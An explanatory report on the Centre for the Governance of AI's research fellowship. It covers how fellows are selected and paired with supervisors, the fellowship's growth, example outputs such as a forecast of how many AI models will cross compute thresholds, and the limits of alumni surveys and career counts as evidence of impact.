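# The GovAI research fellowship: how it pairs fellows with supervisors, and what is known about its results

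## How the fellowship works, from selection to write-up

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff work on AI governance, the study and practice of how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the development and use of AI. GovAI began at Yale University in 2016, according to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a call for applications to its Washington programme. It was later part of Oxford University, which it left in 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). It then relied on a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, for legal status and administrative support until 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The British office moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the full-time staff at 40 by the end of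 that year.

GovAI tries to increase the number of people who can do research like its own, mainly through the Seasonal Fellowship, which is three months of paid, normally full-time work in one of its two offices. Fellows on the Research Track choose a question, work on it with an experienced researcher as their supervisor, and write up the result. Most public information about the fellowship comes from GovAI's own calls for applications, job advertisements and annual reports. These are good evidence of how the fellowship is designed but weaker evidence of how it runs, since outsiders can't tell from a promise of weekly meetings, for example, how often the meetings take place.

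### Selection

Selection for the London Research Track starting on 18 January 2027 began in summer 2026 with a written application. GovAI then asked selected applicants to take an automated test of abstract reasoning, lasting about 20 minutes, and used the results to decide who went through to the second round. In that round, held in August, GovAI paid applicants to complete a remote work test. A remote interview and reference checks followed in September, and decisions in October. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* gives this timetable, and the Washington round followed the same one.

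The reasoning test is a recent addition. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* and *Summer Fellowship 2025* describe selection by written submission, work test and interview. GovAI gives no reason for the change, but applications rose about 27-fold between 2023 and 2025, and an automated test costs little to run on thousands of people.

GovAI looks for four qualities in applicants, or signs that they could develop them. The first is quality of work, meaning clear, even-handed writing and strong reasoning. The second is relevant expertise, which can come from almost any field. No degree is required, although GovAI expects the most promising candidates to have graduate study, research experience or a policy background. The third is team fit, which covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty and a serious interest in a career in the field. The fourth is judgement about which research directions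 deserve priority and which are feasible. This matters more for fellows than for research assistants because fellows have to choose their own projects.

In its 2024 call, GovAI sought applicants who were early in their careers or new to AI governance. In 2025 it also invited established professionals to apply. London cohorts have since included senior government officials, senior academics, lawyers and journalists, as well as recent graduates.

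The winter 2027 round runs from 18 January to 9 April in both London and Washington. London fellows receive £12,000 and Washington fellows $21,000, and both groups get a desk, weekday lunches and help with travel costs. Washington pay has not changed since GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. UK fellows received £9,000 in summer 2024, when the programme was still in Oxford, and £11,000 a year later. GovAI sponsors three-month visas for London but not for Washington, where applicants must already have the right to work in the United States. GovAI has also closed applications for the following round, which runs from 7 June to 27 August 2027 in both cities.

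### The pairing and the twelve weeks

GovAI's research managers, who run the fellowship day to day, recruit supervisors and pair them with incoming fellows. They also collect project suggestions from colleagues and outside contacts. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a GovAI job advertisement from autumn 2026, lists both tasks as part of setting up each cohort. GovAI has not published how it decides on pairings, for example how much weight it gives to subject expertise or whether fellows and supervisors can state a preference.

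GovAI pairs fellows with supervisors while preparing for the cohort, but fellows settle on a research proposal only after arriving. The match is therefore presumably based on a fellow's background and provisional interests, and a fellow who changes direction in the second week could end up with a supervisor who has expertise in a different area. The winter 2027 calls describe no procedure for switching supervisors. Some discussion of topics probably does start early, though, because an advertisement from the beginning of 2025, GovAI's *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)*, lists "Fellow-Supervisor pairing and topic selection" as one part of preparing a cohort.

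Fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field by reading, talking to people and testing ideas, and then agree a proposal with input from their supervisor. Research managers and other GovAI staff also advise on which project and which kind of output would be most valuable for each fellow. The remaining ten weeks are a reasonable amount of time to produce a policy paper, but tight for a journal article, which also has to get through peer review.

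In Washington, fellows meet their supervisors every week. The London call gives no frequency for supervisor meetings, although it describes the same kind of pairing. Around the project, GovAI organises a programme for the whole cohort:

- question-and-answer sessions with people who work in AI governance
- seminars on the subject matter, weekly in London
- workshops on particular skills
- work-in-progress meetings, where fellows comment on each other's drafts and plans
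- social events, and conversations with staff about what job to look for next

The fellowship ends with a write-up. GovAI's call leaves the format open, from blog posts and op-eds to academic articles and longer reports, so long as the work addresses an audience relevant to AI governance. The call does not require fellows to publish. A simple count of papers is therefore a poor measure of a cohort, since a fellow can do what the programme asked by writing a newspaper column rather than a long technical report.

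### Who does what: supervisor and research manager

Each fellow has a supervisor and a research manager, whose roles are fairly distinct. According to GovAI's early 2026 job advertisement, *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, supervisors have "primary responsibility for providing feedback on the fellows' work". Research managers make sure that fellows set clear goals and timelines, and help them finish their projects and look for jobs. They meet each fellow weekly and keep in touch with the supervisor.

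If a fellow were writing about how regulators should audit AI companies, it would mainly be the supervisor who judged whether the argument held up. The research manager would follow up if there were still no draft in week seven, and would check whether the fellow had applied for a think-tank post that closed that Friday.

The supervisor's and research manager's roles overlap in places. The same advertisements say that the manager will give feedback on research plans and outputs, and prefer applicants with research experience for that reason. In Washington, where projects are aimed at American policymakers, GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* asks for broad familiarity with US policy so that the manager can give strategic advice on projects. Fellows there may well get substantive comments from both their supervisor and their manager.

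Early in 2026 GovAI expected each London manager to look after about 15 fellows in a cohort of about 45. By the autumn its job advertisements gave a figure of 10 to 15 per manager, in cohorts of 40 to 50. The Washington figure is about 10, in cohorts of about 20. Fifteen weekly meetings, on top of running events and following up with supervisors, is a full load, so a manager's contact with each project is probably regular but fairly limited. Neither the winter 2027 calls nor the job advertisements give the number of fellows per supervisor or the hours supervision should take.

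Research managers also grade applications, interview candidates, recommend whom to admit and help evaluate the programme's impact. There is a practical case for this, since they know the fellows best, but it means that some of the people assessing whether the fellowship works also helped choose and coach the fellows.

### The Applied Track

In summer 2026 GovAI added a second track to the London fellowship for people who want to work in AI governance in roles that are not mainly research, such as communications, operations, events, fundraising or programme management. It had found that organisations in the field were short of such staff. Fellows on this track have the same pay and dates as those on the Research Track and share a seminar programme with them, but their projects differ.

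At first the difference was small. GovAI's first call, *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, offered fellows projects of their own choice, a mentor from GovAI's team or network, and two weeks to explore before choosing. In the later call, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the projects came from GovAI or from partner organisations, which pitch work they want done. That call lists projects from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, among those of summer 2026, so the design had evidently changed by the time the first cohort was at work. Typical tasks include organising a series of events, developing an outreach strategy for an AI safety organisation, and building internal software for an employer's workflows.

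GovAI's winter 2027 call for the Applied Track no longer mentions a mentor or supervisor, but its autumn 2026 advertisement for a research manager still describes fellows on both tracks as choosing their projects and having a supervisor. One of the two descriptions is probably out of date. If the partner that pitched the project now directs the work, an Applied Track fellowship resembles a placement more than the Research Track does, where fellows work more like graduate students with an unusually short deadline. The partners GovAI has listed more recently include Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, which also fund GovAI.

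### Growth in numbers

The fellowship was small until recently. GovAI's director wrote in the 2024 report that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 in 2021.

| Year | Fellows | Applications | Fellows divided by applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | no figure | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 81 (or 74) | 18,000 | 0.4–0.5% |
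| 2026 | about 100 (planned) | nearly 20,000 a year | about 0.5% |

GovAI's annual report gives two figures for the number of people who took part in the fellowship in 2025. The director's opening note gives 74, while the chapter on talent development gives 81 across two London cohorts and the first Washington one. GovAI does not explain the difference. The higher figure fits the rest of the chapter better, since it matches the reported growth of 125% from 36 fellows, and the planned increase of nearly 25% would bring it to the intended total of about 100.

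There is no final count for 2026 yet, only a plan and some rounded figures. One of GovAI's autumn job advertisements mentions "around 100 places" and another mentions more than 100 participants a year, so the plan seems to have held. The total should rise again in 2027. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, another autumn 2026 advertisement, gives 60 to 70 fellows per season across the two offices, with two seasons a year, or 120 to 140 fellows annually.

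The acceptance rates in the last column of the table are only rough, partly because people often start the fellowship in the calendar year after they apply. The winter and summer 2027 cohorts, for example, both applied in 2026. Some successful candidates presumably decline the offer, so they aren't counted as fellows. GovAI also sometimes reports the number of applicants and sometimes the number of applications, which can differ if one person can apply to several rounds.

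GovAI advertises an acceptance rate of 0.5% for London and 0.2% for Washington. With 40 to 50 places, the London rate implies 8,000 to 10,000 applications per round. With about 20 places, the Washington rate implies about 10,000. At those rates, two London rounds and one in Washington, the pattern for 2026, would have drawn at least 26,000 applications, well above the "nearly 20,000" that GovAI reports for a year. Rounding explains part of the difference. The most likely explanation for the rest is that many people apply in both cities and are counted in both rates. A person's chance of getting a place in either city is therefore probably better than the Washington rate suggests, though still very low.

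The ratio of places to applications fell from 3.6% to under 0.5% because applications grew far faster than places, which more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. The fall does not measure how much better the fellows have become, because nothing published shows how many of the extra applicants were serious contenders.

### Where the supervisors come from

Growth on this scale changed how fellows are paired with supervisors. In the summer 2024 call, GovAI promised each fellow "a primary mentor from the GovAI team", plus introductions to other people with relevant interests, typically affiliates and alumni. Fellows would settle their proposals with input from their mentors and Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director. A year later, GovAI promised a supervisor from "the GovAI team or affiliate network" and no longer mentioned the director. In the winter 2027 calls, the wording is "the GovAI team or network".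 This means that people in GovAI's wider network, who in 2024 gave fellows additional advice, can now be their main supervisors.

In its report on 2023, when it had hosted 24 fellows, GovAI warned that larger cohorts would probably require different structures and "additional external supervision capacity". In its report on 2024, it said it had expanded that capacity significantly, which it attributed to the fellows' growing skills and the quality of their work. It did not explain how these helped. Perhaps busy outside experts are more willing to supervise strong fellows, or perhaps strong fellows need less of their time. In the same report, GovAI promised new processes for selecting supervisors in 2025 but did not describe them.

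GovAI would struggle to supervise all its fellows without outside help. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, with a further 25–50% growth planned for 2026, which would bring it to between 21 and 26. With 60 to 70 fellows per season, including those on the Applied Track, supervising everyone in-house would mean about three fellows for every researcher. The job description for GovAI's permanent researchers, who are confusingly titled Research Fellows, includes mentoring early-career colleagues, but they are also expected to produce their own research.

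It is unclear how many supervisors now come from outside GovAI, because the talent chapters of the three annual reports give no count of supervisors. The number matters because the two arrangements could feel quite different to a fellow. An outside supervisor may know the fellow's subject better than anyone at GovAI and can help the fellow make contacts at another institution. A supervisor in the same office is easier to reach for a short conversation when an argument fails. The weekly meeting with a research manager presumably makes up for some of the distance from an outside supervisor, and GovAI expanded the managers' role over the same period. The 2024 call named a single research manager, while a London cohort of 45 now needs at least three.

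These managers also have the continuing task of recruiting supervisors. For the Washington job, GovAI prefers candidates who already know people in the city's technology policy circles, partly because that would help them find speakers and supervisors. In autumn 2026, GovAI listed the kinds of experienced people AI governance most lacks, putting research supervisors first, ahead of operations and communications leads, research managers and policy advisers. Such people often have the skills but little background in AI governance, so GovAI wants the new programme manager to build routes into the field for them, and suggests a scheme for senior visitors as a possible experiment. The supply of people able to supervise well may limit the size of the fellowship, since the number of applications clearly does not.

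## What fellows have written and where some went next

Published papers cover only part of what fellows do in three months, but they are useful evidence because outsiders can judge the work. Careers are harder to assess because much of the public information about where fellows went next comes from short passages in GovAI's annual reports.

### A forecast from the winter 2025 cohort

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many AI models will be large enough to fall under certain regulations. According to a note on the first page, Kumar, the lead author, did the work as a Winter Fellow at GovAI. Kumar's listed affiliation is the University of Edinburgh, and Manning is a GovAI researcher.

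Some governments decide which AI models to regulate by how much computation went into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic. The EU AI Act puts extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶. The computation used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. By April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. A regulator that underestimates this growth may hire too few staff or impose rules on far more companies than it intended.

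Kumar and Manning simulated future model releases in four steps:

1. They projected the total computation available for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their central case. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the historical growth rate (6.3), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assigned 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
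3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In the central case, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90% of the computation, and models in the next tenfold band down take about 9%.
4. They drew models at random from each size band until the band's computation ran out, then counted the models above each threshold.

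The size of the largest model matters a lot, and they let it use roughly 5% to 50% of a year's training computation. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
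| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models crossing the EU threshold each year also grows, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028 in the median forecast. Kumar and Manning compared this with a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. That rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. It would keep a regulator's workload steadier, but it makes less sense if a model's danger depends on its absolute size.

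When Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, which seems generous, since they had set the simulation's main ranges using data from largely the same years. The year 2024 is a slightly better test because they left it out when fitting the simulation. The median for that year was 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP and the actual count was 24, although they had fixed the year's largest AI model at its real size.

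Kumar and Manning acknowledge other weaknesses. Their dataset, from the research group Epoch AI, includes only notable models, so their medians are probably too low. They chose the three-to-one weighting subjectively, and some of their ranges are based on about six data points. The counts also differ from the number of models that regulations would cover. A model available only in China would fall outside the EU's rules, for example, while a company that modifies someone else's model might be subject to them.

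The project was a sensible size for a fellowship because it had a single question, a public dataset and an existing forecast to build on, and needed no interviews or laboratory. Kumar and Manning finished it quickly, releasing a preprint on 24 April 2025 after the winter cohort began that January.

The paper does not name Kumar's supervisor. Manning is the obvious candidate, as a GovAI researcher and the only co-author. However, according to GovAI's report on 2023, it hired Manning that year to study how automation affects labour, which is a fairly different subject from counting large training runs. If Manning was the supervisor, Kumar probably got some of the specialist advice from other people.

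In the acknowledgements, Kumar and Manning thank Markus Anderljung, who leads GovAI's research and was a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They also thank Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power and a former Winter Fellow, and the entire winter 2025 cohort. For a fellow with a technical policy question, showing a draft to such people may help as much as the formal pairing. But the finished paper doesn't show what any of them changed, or whether Kumar would have written something similar in Edinburgh.

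### Papers that are harder to attribute

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can't manage the risks of AI only by controlling which systems companies build and who may use them. As training gets cheaper, smaller developers will be able to make risky systems, and overseeing all of them would be difficult and undesirable. Restrictions also block useful applications. Removing virology from a model's training, for example, makes it less useful to students as well as to bioterrorists. The paper therefore recommends that society prepare for harmful capabilities that are already widely available.

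The paper sorts such preparations by where they interrupt the harm. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff to steal secrets. The company could make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). The paper is conceptual and presents these measures as illustrations, without testing how well they work.

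Neither the author notes nor the acknowledgements describe the paper as a fellowship project, though it has ties to GovAI. Jamie Bernardi, one of four authors who contributed equally, lists GovAI as an affiliation, and the authors thank participants in GovAI's 2024 Winter Fellowship for conversation and comments on drafts. The thanks show only that fellows discussed the work, as one would expect of colleagues. The authors also worked on the paper for longer than a fellowship lasts. It first appeared in May 2024, and a later version cites web pages they consulted that November.

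Readers can also easily miss work that fellows did. In its report on 2025, GovAI credits the forecast of model numbers to "our researchers" without mentioning that the lead author was a fellow. The report lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for the year but does not mark which came out of the fellowship, so a reader would have to check the notes in each paper. The list can't cover most fellowship projects, since there were far more fellows than papers that year and staff wrote many of the 28.

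GovAI also publishes posts about what each cohort worked on, including *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* for the first Washington cohort. The annual report on 2025 does not give the number of projects that ended in a public write-up, so it is hard to say whether Kumar's preprint is a typical result or an unusually good one.

How much of a project existed before the fellowship also matters. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) says that some members of Kumar's cohort moved into "entirely new intellectual territory" while others extended their previous work. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024) and *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) use the same sentence about the cohorts before and after. A fellow who arrives with a half-developed idea is more likely to publish within a few months, but the fellowship then deserves less of the credit. A fellow who changes field may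 learn more but have less finished work by the twelfth week.

### Lennart Heim's route to RAND

GovAI's report on 2023 describes the career of one fellow, Heim, who joined through the Winter Fellowship "with limited experience". Heim then became a Research Scholar, a one-year visiting position, and later a staff researcher. In early 2024, about two years after arriving, Heim left to lead a technical governance workstream at RAND, a large American research institute, while remaining affiliated with GovAI as an Adjunct Fellow.

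Heim's subject was how governments can use computing hardware to influence the development of AI. Heim's name is on at least a dozen items in GovAI's list of outputs from January 2023 to March 2024, including a study of the data centre industry and a *Foreign Policy* article on Chinese firms evading chip controls. That much work in 15 months supports GovAI's view that Heim quickly became a leading figure in the field, though all of it dates from after the fellowship.

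GovAI calls Heim "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts". Heim's case shows that someone with little experience could go from a three-month fellowship to a senior research job in about two years. But organisations advertise their best results, so Heim's success is weak evidence about what an ordinary fellow can expect.

The fellowship was also much smaller then. Emma Bluemke, who ran GovAI's research management for about two years until early 2024, built it up from a cohort of four with "very little structure". Heim presumably had less formal support than today's fellows, but far more opportunity to get to know GovAI's permanent researchers.

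Fellows can still take the same steps, but there isn't room for many of them. GovAI took on 11 new Research Scholars in 2025. Even if all 11 had been fellows that year, only about one fellow in seven would have moved up. GovAI also offered three former scholars longer-term research jobs.

It is hard to know how much the fellowship contributed to Heim's success. In its report on 2023, GovAI gives three examples of what its first Research Scholars went on to do. One led a team at Demos, a British think tank, another headed a major workstream at RAND, and the third founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. The RAND scholar is almost certainly Heim, whose career is therefore used as evidence for both the fellowship and the scholar programme. This is fair, since Heim went through both. But the year as a scholar, the staff job and Heim's own ability must have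 mattered too, as did the luck of working on chips just as governments became interested in them.

### Where other fellows went

For most other fellows, GovAI's annual reports give examples of employers without naming the people who joined them.

| GovAI's report on | Government | Think tanks and other non-profits | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
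| 2024 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; EU AI Office; US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, SafeAI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |

A programme like GovAI's would want its alumni to work in places like these. The EU AI Office helps to apply the EU's AI rules, and companies such as Google DeepMind have to follow them. However, GovAI's lists don't include numbers or job titles, so a ministry could appear because of one junior analyst. Some fellows may also have had links to these employers before the fellowship. A government official who returned to the same department after three months could be listed in the same way as a graduate who got a first job there.

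The selection process is competitive, so fellows would probably have had a decent chance of a job in AI governance without the fellowship, perhaps a year later or at a less well-known organisation. Knowing only where a fellow went next doesn't show whether the supervisor, the contacts or the line on the CV led to the job, or whether none of them did.

Some people go through more than one such programme, which makes it even harder to assign credit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has its own fellowship. According to IAPS, one of its 2024 fellows accepted a position at GovAI to work on international policy and standards under Robert Trager's supervision. If that person later joined a regulator, IAPS and GovAI could both reasonably count the job as a success, and anyone adding up their results would count it twice.

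## What surveys and career counts show

GovAI's lists of employers leave out most fellows, so judging the whole programme requires broader figures. The three main ones are alumni's own estimates of how much the fellowship helped, GovAI's data on their jobs a year later, and an outsider's count of public profiles.

### GovAI's alumni survey

In 2024 GovAI ran its first comprehensive survey of alumni. The vast majority of respondents believed that the three months had sped up their careers and significantly increased their future impact in AI governance. On average, respondents estimated that the fellowship had advanced their careers by one year and increased their impact by 50%. GovAI also concluded from the answers that the professional contacts alumni made through the fellowship had helped their later careers a lot. It therefore planned more events for fellows and alumni. GovAI held its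 first alumni reunion in 2025.

GovAI did not publish the survey questions, the number of respondents or the response rate. Probably few people responded, since GovAI hosted only 72 fellows from 2022 to 2024 and presumably few before that. If half of those 72 answered, the averages are based on 36 people.

GovAI doesn't say what kind of average it used, either. Suppose nine out of ten alumni estimated their extra impact at 10%, and the other, who met a co-founder during the fellowship, estimated it at 410%. The mean would be 50%, although nobody gave an answer close to that. Impact also has no natural unit, so one person may have been thinking about influence on legislation and another about seniority.

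Since early 2026, GovAI has given a lower figure in its job advertisements, saying that respondents to its "last alumni survey" put the increase in impact at around 40%. This could come from a second survey or a new calculation from the first, and the advertisements don't specify which. If it was a second survey, the fellowship may have become less useful to each person as it grew, but a drop of ten points between two small surveys could easily be noise. GovAI also says in the same advertisements that around 90% of participants found the fellowship much more valuable for their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done.

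To answer a question like that, fellows have to compare their career with the one they would have had without the fellowship, and there is some evidence that people make such comparisons badly. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' ratings of an American job-training programme with estimates of its effects from an experiment. The ratings were unrelated to the estimated effects, but they were related to how well participants were doing afterwards and how much their situation had improved since before the training. If fellows judge in the same way, those who now have good jobs will credit the fellowship whether or not it helped them get those jobs.

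Lam and Valencia (2019), in *Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report*, asked people who had been through a programme where they would be without it. Their answers produced virtually the same scores as their recollections of where they had started, so people seem to assume they would not have progressed without the programme. This would greatly inflate estimates of a programme's effect in AI governance, where the number of jobs was growing and someone seriously interested in the field in 2022 would probably have had better prospects by 2024 anyway.

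Neither study was about people like GovAI's fellows, who may know their job market better than most trainees do. A fellow who turned down a job for the fellowship has a fairly good idea of what they would have done otherwise. The finding about contacts is also more believable than the percentages, because people can usually remember who told them about a vacancy or recommended them for it.

Satisfied and successful alumni are probably also more likely to answer. MATS, a programme that places junior researchers with mentors, mainly in technical AI safety, warns of this bias in its own alumni survey (MATS, 2026). Without a response rate, it is impossible to tell how much the bias matters for GovAI.

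### Jobs a year after the fellowship

About 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends, according to GovAI's report on 2025. Most of the others are in graduate education, in temporary roles or working in other fields, including parts of AI safety outside governance. GovAI doesn't break this 40% down any further.

Data on jobs are better evidence than estimates of impact, because other people can check what job someone has. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which is presumably the source of the 60% figure. But GovAI doesn't give a sample size, say which cohorts it included, or define "longer-term".

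The figure must describe people from 2024 or earlier, when the programme was in Oxford and far smaller. GovAI's director wrote the report's opening note at the start of 2026, when nobody from the 2025 cohorts had been out of the fellowship for a year. Even if GovAI traced all 72 fellows from 2022 to 2024, the result would be only a rough guide to later cohorts. With 72 people, chance alone could move a share of 60% by about 11 percentage points in either direction.

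The employers GovAI names alongside the 60%, such as the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, hired a different group of people, the 2025 graduates. GovAI adds the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Department of War and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in a Washington job advertisement from autumn 2026, again without numbers or dates.

The 60% figure could understate how many alumni stay involved in AI governance, since a fellow who starts a doctorate on AI regulation falls into the other 40%. It could also overstate how many changed careers if it includes officials who returned to their old jobs in AI policy.

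### An outside count of 647 profiles

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships, 118 of them from GovAI. Clay mainly wanted to find out how many people do more than one fellowship. The table shows the five largest programmes in the dataset and the total for all nine.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
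|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Twelve of GovAI's 118 alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 15 of 218 from MATS. GovAI's rate is about one and a half times as high, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap is 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such a gap) of about 3.1 points. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly three samples out of ten. The evidence for a difference in the "before" column is even weaker, with a gap of 2.4 points and a standard error of 4.

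The gap between GovAI and ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, is ten points, or about two standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. Clay describes ERA as something of a feeder for other fellowships and found 13 direct links between it and GovAI, counting people who went straight from one to the other in either direction. GovAI also had nine links with IAPS and seven with Talos Network, which focuses on placements. Some people evidently use one governance fellowship as a step to another.

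Clay thought it didn't "feel enormously efficient" for over 10% of alumni to do another fellowship. Several readers disagreed. One had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this with students trying several internships before graduating. Another saw a fellowship as funding and mentoring for a career change, which may take three months for some people and six for others. A third wondered whether people came back mainly for the money, in which case grants might serve them better.

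The internship comparison seems reasonable for GovAI, since only 12 of its alumni in the dataset went on to another fellowship. But the downside is greater than for most internships, because GovAI rejects more than 99% of applicants and each returning fellow takes a place that could have gone to a newcomer.

All these counts depend on what people choose to put on LinkedIn. Clay expects people to leave out less prestigious fellowships, so the counts would miss some of the earlier ones. Current participants haven't had time to do another fellowship, so the "after" figures are probably too low as well.

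Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. This fits MATS, which had claimed 446 alumni, according to one reader. It doesn't fit GovAI, where 118 profiles would be more than three-quarters of the 153 fellows it hosted from 2022 to 2025. Either GovAI's fellows are unusually likely to list the fellowship, or the 118 include people who held other positions there.

### Reconciling 60% with 80%

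Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide what counted, and describes the result as directional. When a reader asked for the definition, Clay replied that there hadn't been a formal one.

GovAI's 60% covers only longer-term jobs in AI governance, while Clay's 80% covers work in AI safety generally. Clay probably counted some people whom GovAI would put in its other 40%, such as technical safety researchers and people in temporary posts. If half of that 40% met Clay's looser standard, GovAI's figure would also be 80%.

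The people counted also differ, since GovAI supplied only 18% of Clay's profiles and MATS supplied a third. Even if 60% of GovAI's fellows met Clay's definition, the overall figure would still reach 80% provided the other eight programmes averaged about 84%. Clay's count may also miss people who left the field and removed the fellowship from their profiles or never listed it.

The two counts also differ in timing. GovAI looked at what everyone was doing one year after their fellowship, while Clay looked at what people were doing when the dataset was made, whether they had finished years earlier or were still taking part. The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither is a good check on the other.

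A related argument is about what should count as a good outcome. One reader wanted to know how many alumni worked for the companies building the most advanced AI, and in which roles, because those companies create the risks that the fellowships exist to reduce. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. The reader still wanted figures for each company, with safety roles separated from others, since someone who helps a company build more powerful systems might do harm on balance.

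For GovAI this is partly a disagreement about aims. Advising AI companies is part of its work, and it lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the places where its alumni have become influential. A former fellow on a company's policy team could count towards GovAI's 60% and also be one of Clay's 30. Without job titles, outsiders can't tell how many former fellows are counted in both.

### What would have happened anyway

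The fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to fellows and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe the second directly. GovAI selects fellows strictly, so many of them would probably have found work in AI governance anyway.

GovAI's published figure is compatible with the fellowship having a large effect or none. To take invented numbers, if 45% of rejected applicants as strong as the fellows had longer-term AI governance roles a year later, the fellowship would account for only 15 of the 60 percentage points. If 20% had such roles, it would account for 40 points, and if 60% did, for none.

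The result would also depend on when GovAI made the comparison. If the fellowship mainly brings careers forward by a year, as alumni estimated, fellows would be well ahead of similar applicants after one year, but those applicants would later catch up. The head start would still have some value in a field where many people think the next few years matter most, but it wouldn't mean that more people had entered the field permanently.

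A gap in fellows' favour might not mean that the fellowship has added anyone to the field, even in the short run. Laura Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that an employer who doesn't hire a programme's graduate may hire someone equally good instead. In that case the programme has mainly changed who gets the job. One reader replied that careful selection is useful in itself, because it saves employers the work of finding good candidates. This is probably true of GovAI, which recommends candidates to other organisations on request.

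Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, searched the public material of 17 AI safety talent programmes for evidence of counterfactual effects. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. GovAI was not one of the 17, but its annual reports and job advertisements contain no comparison of this kind either.

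Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Selection is imprecise, so the two groups should be about equally promising. A programme would choose its measure of success in advance, for example full-time work in the field 18 months after the decision, and then look up both groups on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so nobody would have to fill in a survey. The programme would need fresh consent from past applicants, or a documented legal justification, to use their scores this way.

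GovAI has many narrowly rejected applicants to compare with its fellows, but few fellows. A simple comparison needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 45%. GovAI hosted 153 fellows from 2022 to 2025, and only some of them were borderline cases. It would have to combine many cohorts or, as Thomas-Walters recommends for small programmes, pool its data with other programmes.

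A reader who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, raised the more basic objection that a study of borderline applicants will miss most of the programme's effect if the best three people in a cohort achieve more than everyone else combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to borderline ones. Both could be right, since a small improvement to an exceptional career might be worth more than a large improvement to an ordinary one. Testing this would require rejecting some top applicants at random, which few programmes would accept.

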